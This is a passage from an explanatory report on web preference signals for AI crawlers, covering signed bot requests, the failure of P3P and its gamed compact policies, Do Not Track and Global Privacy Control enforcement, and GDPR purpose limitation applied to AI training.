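                   created      = 9 December 2026, 09:00:00
                   expires      = 9 December 2026, 09:01:00
                   key          = the public key's identifier
                   tag          = web-bot-auth
Signature:         a code computed from all of this with the private key
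```

The newspaper's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks whether the code matches. Only someone with the private key could have produced it. If an impostor changes the site's name or the expiry time, the check fails, and a copied signature expires after a minute. Signatures are a clear improvement on the User-Agent string and on lists of network addresses, which operators have to update whenever they change servers.

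The signature proves that whoever controls ExampleBot's key signed a request to this site at about nine o'clock. It doesn't prove that ExampleBot's operator is honest, or even a registered company. An operator that wants its bot to pass for an ordinary browser, as Amazon accused Perplexity of doing, can leave the signature out.

The signature proves nothing about later use, because the operator computes it before the newspaper sends the article. An operator could include "search only" among the signed parts, so that it could not later deny having said so. The newspaper could then compare this signed promise with any evidence of training. This would make a breach more damaging to the operator but no easier to discover.

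Cloudflare has proposed something similar for requests that pass through several companies. According to PPC Land, a header would list the operator behind the request and its declared use of the content, as in `for="openai";use="reference"`. "Reference" means the operator may index the page, quote from it and link back. Operators that abuse these declarations would lose their Verified status, which they need for sites to be able to admit them. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so this is a heavier penalty than a single newspaper could impose. In a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, news publishers that blocked AI crawlers by themselves lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

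Cloudflare still has to notice the abuse. It could catch a chatbot that reproduces whole articles, because the answers are visible, but it can't see what is in a training set any better than the newspaper can.

### The cost to small and anonymous operators

Critics of identification worry that it would entrench well-known companies. In a small example from the Duke experiment, even the strictest robots.txt file admitted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and bingbot, at the university's request. The same file would have disallowed a new search engine's crawler, no matter how carefully the search engine handled the pages.

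A student can generate a signing key and put it online in an afternoon, but getting a site to trust the key is much harder. Under the rules Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026), sites can set separate policies for search, agents and training, but unverified bots remain blocked by default. One company's decision about who counts as verified can therefore keep a small archive or a university project out of much of the web. Some people also have good reasons not to identify themselves. A journalist checking whether a shop charges different customers different prices would learn little if her program announced itself.

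Cloudflare argues that the present arrangement already favours large companies. It says sites face a "Faustian bargain" with search providers that use the same crawler for training, because sites can't refuse one use without losing the other. It also says this tempts newcomers to evade the rules to catch up. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google's mixed crawler lets it see about twice as much of the web as leading AI companies do. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument, but the incentive it describes is real. Better identification wouldn't remove it, because a newspaper that depends on Google for most of its readers will admit Googlebot whether or not its requests are signed.

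The objection is strongest for light use. If someone's assistant opens three articles and keeps nothing, the newspaper gains little from knowing who operates it, and readers lose some privacy. A site could let unsigned visitors read at roughly the pace of a person and ask for a signature only from those who want hundreds of pages. A small archive might be able to build up a good record using a stable key without a legal name, though the newspaper would not know whom to sue. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who wants to copy the whole site to name someone who can be held accountable.

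A limit on unsigned visits would also be fairly easy to get around. A company that wants the archive for training could use thousands of home internet connections and request only three articles a day through each. In the newspaper's log, these requests would look like visits from thousands of regular readers.

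## Why P3P failed

Cloudflare's proposal that crawlers declare a use with each request has a precedent from 2002, in which websites declared their purposes and the visitor was the principal. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, let a website publish a machine-readable statement of what it did with its visitors' data. A visitor's browser could compare this statement with her privacy settings. If the two didn't match, the browser could warn her or block the site's cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser to recognise it later.

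P3P became an official W3C standard in April 2002 (W3C, 2002), after five years of work by privacy advocates, technology companies, data protection commissioners and online retailers. Cranor recounts in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had taken an interest in online privacy in the mid-1990s. Nobody could expect people to read a long privacy policy at every site they visited, which would take 244 hours a year by one estimate Cranor cites. She chaired the P3P group and later published much of the evidence that P3P didn't work.

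P3P was originally meant to let browsers negotiate with sites over privacy. The group dropped negotiation because it was complicated, industry showed little interest, and some members doubted that consumers would benefit. Without it, browsers could only accept or reject what a site declared.

### Twelve purposes

A full P3P policy was a file in XML, a format for structured text. For each set of data, the site chose from 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention periods. These were the purposes:

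| Purpose | What the site does with the data |
|---|---|
| `current` | Provides the service the visitor asked for |
| `admin` | Runs the website and its computers |
| `develop` | Does research and development without connecting the data to the visitor |
| `tailoring` | Adapts the site for the current visit only |
| `pseudo-analysis` | Studies a profile linked to an ID code but not to a person |
| `pseudo-decision` | Chooses content or ads for a visitor it hasn't identified |
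| `individual-analysis` | Studies data about an identified visitor |
| `individual-decision` | Makes decisions about an identified visitor, such as which products to recommend |
| `contact` | Sends marketing by email, post or other means except telephone |
| `telemarketing` | Sells by telephone |
| `historical` | Preserves data for history under a particular law or policy |
| `other-purpose` | Does something else, which the site explains in words |

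For every purpose except `current`, the site could add that visitors had to opt in or could opt out. If the newspaper had run an email newsletter in 2002 and also sent subscribers offers, its statement might have looked like this, in simplified form:

```
<STATEMENT>
  <PURPOSE>   <current/> <contact required="opt-out"/> </PURPOSE>
  <RECIPIENT> <ours/> </RECIPIENT>
  <RETENTION> <stated-purpose/> </RETENTION>
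  <DATA>      email address </DATA>
</STATEMENT>
```

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs et al., 2006) gives the example of Claudia, who visits an online shop. The home page's policy covers only ordinary server logs, which she has set her browser to accept, so she sees no message. At the checkout, the shop asks for her telephone number. If she has set her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her number, it shows a warning. If she has asked for a warning only when a site would share the number or use it for something beyond her order, the browser shows no warning, because the shop's policy rules out both.

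P3P forbade false or misleading statements but had no technical means of making a site do what it had stated. It left enforcement to the law and to industry programmes.

### What Internet Explorer checked

Internet Explorer 6 never used these full policies to decide whether to accept a cookie. It read a compact policy, a string of three- and four-character tokens that the server sent with the cookie. For the newsletter, the string might be:

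```
P3P: CP="CAO CUR CONo OUR STP ONL"
```

`CAO` means readers can see their contact details and some of the other data the newspaper holds on them. `CUR` and `CONo` are the two purposes, and the small `o` marks the opt-out. The last three tokens cover the recipient, the retention period and the type of data.

Microsoft (2001) explained before the release that the browser would call a compact policy unsatisfactory if the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without giving the visitor a choice. The newspaper's string passes only because the small `o` means readers can opt out.

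The consequences were worst for third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the visitor has opened, usually an advertiser. Microsoft's *TechNet Chat* summarises the default settings, which cover the first three rows below:

| Compact policy | Cookie from the site itself | Third-party cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unsatisfactory | Deleted after the session | Blocked |
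| None | Accepted, but not sent when the site is a third party | Blocked |
| Made-up tokens only | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row follows from how the browser applied the rule, which was to search the string for forbidden combinations, ignore tokens it didn't recognise, and never check that the required ones were present. The browser blocked an advertiser's cookie if the advertiser sent no policy or admitted to marketing without an opt-out, but allowed it if the advertiser sent `HONK`.

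This was a flaw in P3P's design as well as a programming mistake. Under P3P's rules, browsers were supposed to ignore undefined tokens so that later versions could add new ones. Sites declared only the practices they engaged in, so a missing token meant that a site didn't engage in that practice. Read literally, a policy with no valid tokens describes a site that collects and uses no data, which is about as good for privacy as a policy can be.

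People noticed the loophole before the standard was finished. In January 2002, somebody proposed sending a policy that would pass the filter, along with an extra token that in effect meant "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that this clearly violated P3P, since an unknown token doesn't change the meaning of the others. She added that many people thought the FTC would see it as deceptive.

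Compact policies could also misrepresent sites that tried to be accurate. A full policy could state that a shop shared anonymous preferences but not contact details. The compact version combined all the data and all the recipients in one string, so the shop appeared to share everything. A proposed fix never reached Internet Explorer.

### How many sites used P3P

Byers, Cranor and Kormann carried out the first automated survey in 2003. They took ten lists of websites, including popular sites, online shops and government pages, and checked 5,856 sites for a P3P policy. They found one at 588, or about 10% of the sites they could reach. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, went back to the same lists in February 2006:

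| List | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| US government sites | 2.1% | 32.4% |
| News sites | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Children's sites | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Online shops | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Most popular sites (85) | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| All ten lists | 10.3% | 13.6% |

The increase on government sites followed a 2002 law that required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. These sites accounted for about two thirds of the overall growth, while P3P use fell slightly among online shops and more among the most popular sites.

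Even these figures overstate how many site owners had chosen P3P. In a separate test with about 20,000 ordinary search terms, 10% of the results had a policy, but more than a quarter of those policies were Yahoo's. Yahoo automatically attached its policy to the sites it hosted, whatever those sites did with data. During eight weeks of monitoring in 2006, another 11 policies became unreadable because someone had added a badly configured robots.txt file that blocked P3P software.

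Many policies also contained errors. Cranor and colleagues tested 14,720 and found syntax errors in 73%. Most of these were harmless, such as using an outdated version, and only 9% of the policies had errors that stopped software from evaluating the policy. The researchers found worse problems when they compared the P3P policies of 21 popular sites with the sites' written policies. All 21 pairs differed on the purposes of data collection. Eight sites disclosed in their written policies that they might send readers marketing, but left this out of the P3P versions.

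The bank Wachovia let people open accounts online while its P3P policy declared that it collected no contact information. When the researchers asked about this, customer service denied that the bank had ever had a P3P policy.

Some errors counted against the site. Yahoo, perhaps because it hosted so many other businesses, declared that it might collect health and political information that its written policy didn't mention. But at a medium privacy setting, seven of the 21 popular sites would have passed a check that their written policies should have failed, misleading users who relied on the software.

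### Copied strings and made-up tokens

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected the compact policies that Internet Explorer used from 33,139 websites. They used a program to check them for invalid tokens, missing required tokens and contradictions, such as a promise to keep no personal data alongside a token for storing it indefinitely. They found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. P3P required every compact policy to have a full policy behind it, but 79% of the sites had none.

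Under the default settings, the browser accepted cookies from 98% of the sites with faulty policies and more than 99% of those with error-free ones. It blocked almost no sites that sent a policy of any kind, so the high pass rate for faulty policies is mostly evidence of a weak filter rather than widespread cheating.

The copied policies are better evidence of what site owners were doing. Microsoft's support site recommended the string `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking by mistake. The string is invalid because it has no tokens for retention or type of data. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, nearly a quarter of all the faulty policies.

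A 2002 blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's site offered a longer string that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". That string appeared 4,360 times in the sample. It contains no detectable errors, so these sites aren't among the 11,176 with errors, but it declares that the site keeps no information identified with the visitor. When the researchers checked 30 of the sites by hand, half had no written privacy policy that they could find, and none of the other policies properly matched the string. Together, the two copied strings made up more than a fifth of the sample. The sample consists of web addresses, though, and one hosting company could be responsible for thousands of them. The share with errors is 34% by web address but 24% by domain.

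Some of the largest companies didn't try to make their compact policies look plausible. Amazon's was only `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`. By 2010, Facebook had switched to two valid tokens about resolving disputes, which gave no information about data. After *Token Attempt* appeared, Facebook replaced them with a sentence beginning "Facebook does not have a P3P policy" and a link to an explanation. Internet Explorer didn't recognise any of these words as tokens and accepted the cookies.

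Google did much the same. In February 2012, Microsoft executive Dean Hachamovitch accused it of bypassing users' preferences by sending a P3P policy that said it was not a P3P policy, Out-Law reported. In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone replied for Google that complying with P3P while providing modern web features was impractical, and that Microsoft knew this.

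Google had a point about the age of the standard, and Cranor thinks that an accurate compact policy would probably have got Facebook's third-party cookies blocked. But the user's settings called for blocking them. The companies could have sent no policy and accepted the default. Instead, they sent a sentence that people could read as a refusal to take part, knowing that the browser would respond by allowing the cookies.

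### Competing explanations

Rigo Wenning, W3C's lawyer and an editor of P3P 1.1, blamed browser makers. "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure," he told Out-Law News (2009). He said sites had published their P3P information and browsers did nothing with it. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported P3P. A request for full support, Mozilla's *[P3P] Implement 100% Support for W3C P3P Platform for Privacy Preferences*, stayed open for about six years before Mozilla declined it. Internet Explorer could translate a full policy into English, but users had to find the right menu. Cranor's informal polls suggest that almost nobody outside privacy circles had heard of P3P.

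The end of the P3P group fits this account too. In November 2006, W3C announced that the group was closing after successfully completing its work (Lesch, 2006). That same month, the group published version 1.1 only as a note, explaining that it was "lacking the necessary support from implementers". W3C retired the document in 2018.

An experiment by Cranor's group supports Wenning's belief that better displays would have helped. The researchers had 89 people buy two products with their own credit cards, using a search engine that could show a privacy rating beside each shop. They set prices so that the shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Most people bought from the cheapest shop when they saw no ratings, but a significant number paid more for privacy when ratings were shown, especially for the more sensitive product. The ratings worked best in the search results, before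 people had opened a shop's page. No major browser offered anything similar.

But Wenning's explanation doesn't account for `HONK`. Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, did act on P3P, and sites responded by learning what it would accept. If Firefox had copied its rule, the same strings would have worked there.

Cranor puts more weight on the lack of any penalty. At a W3C workshop in 2002, officials from the European Commission, Ontario and New York said that a P3P policy was as binding on a company as a written one. The FTC also appeared able to act against false policies. Yet as of June 2012, Cranor knew of no public enforcement action anywhere based on P3P. Private lawsuits moved slowly. A court dismissed a case against Amazon in 2011, largely because the customers hadn't alleged any harm, then let one revised claim proceed the next year. TRUSTe, which certified websites'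 privacy practices, didn't check compact policies, and 34% of those on its certified sites had errors, the same share as on other sites.

An FTC case against Google suggests that enforcement might have helped P3P. In August 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over tracking cookies in Safari, which never used P3P. Google had told Safari users in plain English that the browser's default settings would block those cookies. The FTC could charge Google over this statement partly because an earlier settlement already barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC brought no such case over the P3P header Google sent to Internet Explorer.

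Better software could have replaced part of this enforcement. Leon and colleagues suggest that if Internet Explorer had rejected invalid policies, companies would have corrected them, though they admit that companies might then have made errors that are harder to detect. Rejecting invalid policies would have eliminated `AMZN`, but the O'Reilly string is valid, so only someone who knew what a site did could have told that it was false.

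Companies usually complained about complexity. Amazon eventually adopted a compact policy that looked valid, but wrote in its full policy that the "binary limitations" of the format couldn't express its practices. Others complained that P3P exposed too much detail. Cranor agrees that the vocabulary confused people. Commercial sites declared the `historical` purpose, which was meant for records kept under a preservation law. More than 70% of the mistakes about purposes at the 21 popular sites involved customising and profiling, which are hard to tell apart. People proposed about three dozen types of recipient during the drafting. The group settled on six, and Cranor later found that users needed only three.

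P3P's complexity probably explains the mistakes at sites that tried to describe their practices, but it is a poor explanation for the thousands that pasted in a string from a blog without trying. Cranor also notes that few critics gave concrete examples of what P3P couldn't express.

She considers weak incentives the largest barrier to adoption. The technology analyst Esther Dyson had warned in 1997 that disclosure schemes often fail without strong pressure from government or the public. By 2002, that pressure had eased. After that, most sites adopted P3P only to keep Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies, so they gave the browser no more than it checked for.

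The government sites are the best test of this explanation, because the law gave them a different reason to adopt P3P. Their use of it rose about fifteenfold. A 2005 study that Cranor and colleagues cite found syntax errors in only 13% of policies on a list of government sites, compared with 69% on a list of sites with a commercial privacy seal. Government sites probably had simpler practices to describe, and two thirds of them still had no P3P policy in 2006. Even so, the legal duty seems to have led to more policies and better ones.

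Some critics opposed P3P from the start. Jason Catlett of the privacy company Junkbusters wrote in 1999 that industry groups were using it "as an excuse to delay the progress of genuine enforceable privacy rights". P3P's supporters answered that it was meant to complement such rights. Cranor wrote in 2012 that the United States was more or less where it had been in 1996, with regulators again asking companies for more transparency and voluntary codes. This fits Catlett's claim but doesn't show that P3P caused the delay, since Congress also passed no general privacy law in the decade after the P3P group closed. Catlett's argument is mainly about P3P's effect on legislation, and it explains P3P's failure only indirectly, through the lack of penalties.

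### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two later signals help separate these explanations, because each changed some of the conditions. Both are a single line that the browser sends with every request:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The `DNT` line is Do Not Track, which privacy researchers proposed in 2009 and the FTC's staff supported in 2010. It had a single term, and by the end of 2012 Internet Explorer, Firefox, Safari and Chrome could all send it. Do Not Track still did not do well, which suggests that complexity and missing browser support were not the only reasons P3P failed.

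Most websites ignored the browser signal Do Not Track. No US law required them to obey it, and a California law in force since 2014 only made them disclose how they responded. The advertising industry had promised at a White House event in 2012 to honour a browser signal. That year, Microsoft decided to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and the industry refused to honour it, arguing that a default didn't express anyone's choice. A W3C group spent years arguing about what counted as tracking, then closed in January 2019. A Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn in 2023 for announcing that it ignored the signal, but by then few companies were paying attention to Do Not Track. Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

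The `Sec-GPC` line is Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers introduced in 2020. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but California's privacy law already gave people a right to stop businesses from selling their data, and its regulations required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid request. When the state brought its first case over the signal, Chrome, Safari and Edge still had no built-in setting for it, so it had less browser support than Do Not Track had at its height.

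That case was against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in August 2022. Investigators had visited its website with the signal switched on and seen that data kept flowing to other companies. More cases have followed:

| Company | Date | Payment | What California alleged about opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | It kept sharing data with advertisers after people had opted out |
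| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | It didn't honour opt-out signals |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | It applied the signal only to the device in use, even for people who had logged in |

The Healthline case also involved purpose. The health website had shared the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness, and California argued that readers wouldn't expect this use of their data.

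By the start of 2026, twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas, required businesses covered by their privacy laws to honour such signals. In September 2025, three years after the Sephora case, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that ignored them, so enforcement hadn't produced full compliance. The payments are also small for a company like Disney. But ignoring Global Privacy Control is now a legal risk for a business in the United States, which ignoring Do Not Track never was.

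The comparison between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control supports Cranor's view that a signal needs to be backed by a penalty. The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control also has a narrower meaning, set by law. The Do Not Track group had to write its own definition of tracking, with the companies it would restrict taking part. Wenning's argument also partly holds, because a legal right to send a signal is of little use to someone whose browser can't send it. A California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out setting from 1 January 2027.

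### P3P and AI preference signals

Websites used P3P to describe their own conduct, whereas a newspaper that writes "no training" today is telling other companies what to do.

| | P3P | AI preference signals |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | A website, about its own use of data | A publisher, about other companies' use of its content |
| Who must obey | The website has to keep its own word, and the browser acts on it | The AI company has to read the signal and follow it |
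| Number of terms | 12 purposes, plus data categories, recipients and retention periods | Three uses in AIPREF's current draft, one in the shared token |
| Effect of silence | Internet Explorer blocked a third party's cookies | AIPREF treats the preference as unknown |
| Who gains from lying | The website that makes the declaration | An AI company that promises to obey and then doesn't |

Because of this reversal, a publisher has little reason to send the equivalent of `HONK`. Its signal is an instruction, so the signal can't misdescribe the publisher's conduct, and a nonsensical signal would only leave the publisher's articles unprotected. The publisher could still refuse training on content it doesn't own, but doing so wouldn't gain it the kind of access that a false P3P policy gained for a website.

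Publishers may well copy robots.txt rules as sites copied P3P policies, though. A site owner who copies a blog's robots.txt group for the training token may not know that Google will also take the site out of Gemini's grounded answers. A hosting company could add the same refusal to every site it runs, as Yahoo did with its P3P policy. A survey of robots.txt files would then count thousands of these refusals as preferences, even though nobody had thought about them.

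AI companies, which might benefit from breaking the rule, also make fewer statements than P3P sites did. A P3P site published its compact policy even when the policy was false, and Leon and colleagues could collect 33,139 policies in a month. An AI company can ignore a refusal without publishing anything false about the article. It may have made a general promise, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's promises to honour the shared token. In the United States, the FTC might use the authority it never used against P3P policies to treat breaking such a promise as deceptive, but a company that has promised nothing avoids that risk.

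Internet Explorer could at least act for the user by refusing a cookie, whether or not the website's operator agreed. An AI preference signal relies on the company that receives it to carry it out. In this respect, the signals are closer to Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, which also send a person's instruction to a company with a reason to ignore it. The small number of terms is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Do Not Track had only one term, and its supporters and advertisers still couldn't agree on what it covered, much as AIPREF's members still argue about grounding.

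California's method of enforcement won't carry over easily to AI training, because investigators couldn't watch a company train on an article. With Sephora, they could switch on Global Privacy Control, open the company's website and watch where the data went.

Crawlers' declarations about themselves could have the same weakness as P3P. If a newspaper's server admits any crawler that declares "search", it is applying Internet Explorer's rule, and operators will quickly learn which word to send. Cloudflare's plan is stricter, because operators could lose their Verified status for a false declaration. That gives them a reason to be truthful that Facebook and Amazon didn't have, as long as somebody can find out what the operators did with the pages.

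## Purpose limitation under the GDPR and how it is enforced

P3P left enforcement to others, and nobody enforced it. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, also makes organisations declare their purposes, but it lets regulators fine those that don't keep to them. Under Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Since May 2018, regulators have been able to fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. They can also demand internal records and inspect a company's systems.

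Purpose limitation protects people, so the newspaper can't use it to defend its articles. A defendant named in the court story can rely on it, because his name and conviction are personal data, but he doesn't choose the permitted purposes. As in P3P, the organisation using the data states them. It has to tell people what they are, and tell them about any new purpose before using the data for it.

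### How specific a purpose must be

Purpose limitation would not restrict a company that could state its purpose as "any business purpose". In 2013, the EU's national regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it does and doesn't include. They considered "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" usually too vague without more detail. Their opinion was about the GDPR's predecessor, but the rule has hardly changed, and lawyers still consult the opinion. Conaty (2022), in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, found little newer guidance on how to judge a change of purpose.

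How a company words its purpose also affects how other GDPR rules apply. The company has to choose a legal basis for each purpose, such as consent or a contract, and may collect only the data needed for that purpose. Becker's *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis* therefore treats defining the purpose as the start of the whole legal analysis.

France's regulator, the CNIL, has applied the standard to AI. It considers "developing a generative AI" too broad and asks developers to name the type of model and the main functions they expect it to have. A developer could comply by writing that it is building a language model that answers questions, translates, summarises and writes code. That description is more specific but still covers most of what people do with a chatbot.

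### A support chat becomes training data

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example asks her airline's support chat for a refund because she was in hospital on the day of her flight. She describes her illness and attaches a doctor's letter. The airline has told customers that it uses these chats to handle their requests. A year later, it wants to train a model on the chats.

An organisation could ask a person for consent to use her data for a new purpose, or a law may permit the change. In 2023, for example, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a Swedish court could order a company to hand over a staff register, compiled for tax inspectors, as evidence in a civil case. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* explains that the GDPR's rules on changed purposes apply to such orders, as do the tests of necessity and proportionality.

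Without consent or such a law, the airline has to decide whether training is compatible with handling requests. Article 6(4) lists five factors, and the answer depends on what the airline wants to build:

| Factor | A model that sorts this airline's support messages | A general chatbot that the airline sells to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since sorting helps staff answer | Weak |
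| Context and relationship | A customer might expect the airline to learn from its chats | She wouldn't expect to help build a product for strangers |
| Nature of the data | Includes illness, which counts against reuse | The same |
| Consequences for her | A message may reach the wrong department | The chatbot may repeat parts of her story to other people |
| Safeguards | The airline can remove names and letters, and keep the model in-house | It can remove names, but buyers control how they use the model |

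The first model would probably pass if the airline removed names, booking numbers and medical details before training. The second would probably fail. The GDPR gives the factors no weights, and the list isn't exhaustive, so lawyers could easily disagree about a model in between, such as a chatbot that answers this airline's own customers. Whatever the result, health data need a separate exception under Article 9.

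This test is more flexible than the formal models. A system using the purpose tree of Byun and colleagues would block the training unless somebody had placed it below customer support in the tree. Article 6(4) allows a different purpose if it is close enough to the original one. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing about machine learning, say the GDPR permits such changes only under narrow conditions. The airline carries out the assessment itself, so how narrow those conditions are in practice depends first on the airline.

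The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but now relies more on lists. According to *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the UK regulator (the ICO), a company that collected data with consent generally needs new consent for a new use, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Reuse for research is easier if the company originally relied on a legal basis other than consent.

### The test database in Digi

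The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the compatibility test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, decided in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer data into a test database after a server failure in 2018. More than a year later, an ethical hacker told the company he had got into the database and could reach the data of about 322,000 customers. Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the database and reported the incident to the Hungarian regulator, which fined it about €270,000.

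According to GALA's *To copy or not to copy*, the regulator thought Digi should have deleted or anonymised the copy once it had fixed the errors. After that, Digi had no legitimate purpose for keeping it.

The Court held that purpose limitation doesn't necessarily forbid such a copy. It looked for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new one, and asked whether the new use departed from what customers could legitimately expect. Digi had collected the data to provide a service under contract, and errors in its customer database could disrupt that service. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that the testing was found compatible with the original purpose. It also suggests that satisfying one factor in Article 6(4) may be enough. That seems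 too generous, because a company has to take all the factors into account.

However, the Court said that a separate rule on storage allowed Digi to keep the copy only for as long as the tests and corrections required.

The airline could rely on this judgment if it used real chats to find out why its support software was losing messages. Training a model on the chats is harder to justify, because the airline can answer the traveller without a new model. The case note *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022) stresses that the Court requires a concrete link, and a general hope of improving customer service is a rather weak link. Digi could also delete its test database, but the airline would have no comparable way to remove the traveller's chat from a trained model.

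### How often regulators punish a change of purpose

The EU has no official count of fines for breaking purpose limitation. The best-known unofficial source, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker run by the law firm CMS, had recorded 2,245 fines worth about €5.65 billion by March 2025. The most common grounds were the lack of a legal basis, breaches of general principles and poor security. The general principles include purpose limitation, fairness, accuracy, data minimisation and several others, so the total for that group doesn't show how many fines were for breaking purpose limitation.

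Reading the individual entries helps only a little, because regulators often cite five or six provisions in one decision and impose a single fine for all of them. The tracker also covers only fines made public and leaves out most warnings and orders. In an academic count, Jukka Ruohonen and Kalle Hjerppe found that decisions most often cited the articles on general principles, legal basis and security, but their count doesn't separate the individual principles within Article 5.

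Purpose limitation appears to be a secondary ground in the largest cases. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, for example, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But some smaller decisions are based directly on purpose limitation.

Belgium's first GDPR fine, in May 2019, is the clearest example of purpose limitation being enforced. Residents had contacted a mayor through their architect about a change to a property development, and the messages included their email addresses. The day before the 2018 local election, the mayor used those addresses to send them campaign material. The regulator fined him €2,000 because he had obtained the addresses for an official matter and used them to seek votes.

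Until 2020, the Dutch tax administration kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, many of them wrongly. In April 2022, the regulator fined it €3.7 million and, unusually, published the sum for each breach. These included €750,000 for failing to specify the list's purpose in advance and €1 million for having no legal basis.

Italy fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. The American company had copied billions of photos from the web to build a search engine for faces, which it sold to police forces. Among other breaches, the regulator found that Clearview had used the photos for a different purpose from the one people had posted them for. It also ordered the company to delete Italians' data. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it complained that fines from several other European regulators had not changed the company's conduct.

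### Twitter's security numbers

The United States has no general rule like Article 5(1)(b), but a company can face legal action there for using data for a new purpose if it has misled people. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, for example by sending a login code. More than 140 million people provided them. Twitter then let advertisers match these details against their own customer lists and show targeted ads to the users who matched.

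In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle charges by the FTC and the US Justice Department. It also had to let users secure their accounts without a phone number, and it could no longer profit from data it had collected deceptively. The government had a strong case because Twitter was already under a 2011 order not to misrepresent its privacy practices.

The FTC mainly charged Twitter with deception, so its case depended largely on what Twitter had told its users. If Twitter had asked for phone numbers "for security and advertising", the FTC would have had much less to charge it with. Under the GDPR, a vague or very broad purpose can itself be a breach, even if the company does exactly what it announced.

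### AI training before regulators and courts

The main European guidance on training AI models is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a developer with a legitimate interest may sometimes train on personal data without consent. The developer has to identify that interest, show that it needs the data, and check that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the interest. Those people's reasonable expectations matter here, as they do under Article 6(4).

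The opinion lists respect for robots.txt and similar exclusions among the measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test when it collects data from the web. Ignoring a publisher's "no training" line wouldn't automatically break the GDPR, but it could count against the developer.

The EDPB expressly left the compatibility of purposes out of the opinion, so the airline will find a good deal of advice there on whether it has a legitimate interest in training, but almost none on whether it may reuse support chats as training data at all.

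In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Many of those posts were written years before chatbots were widely known. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would be equally effective, and that users could object or make their posts private. But the proceedings were urgent and the court examined the case only summarily, so the ruling is weaker evidence of what the GDPR permits than a full judgment would be. In August 2025, another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application because it saw no urgency.

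Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company hadn't identified a legal basis before training on personal data. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The same regulator fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, again partly over its legal basis.

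These disputes were mainly about whether a company had a legal basis for its AI, which is a separate requirement from purpose limitation. They leave it unclear how a court would treat the airline's chats. The Cologne ruling helps the airline somewhat, but it concerned public posts, not a private conversation about an illness.

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of these changes is law yet, although the package's amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026. The provision on AI training has already disappeared and come back:

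| Date | Step | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | A new Article 88c names legitimate interest as a legal basis |
| April 2026 | Draft for the member states | Drops the article |
| June 2026 | Draft negotiating position | A recital, or explanatory paragraph, accepts legitimate interest "where appropriate" |
| October 2026 | Agreed position of the member states | The article returns as Article 88bis |
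| February 2027 | Parliament's position expected | Open |

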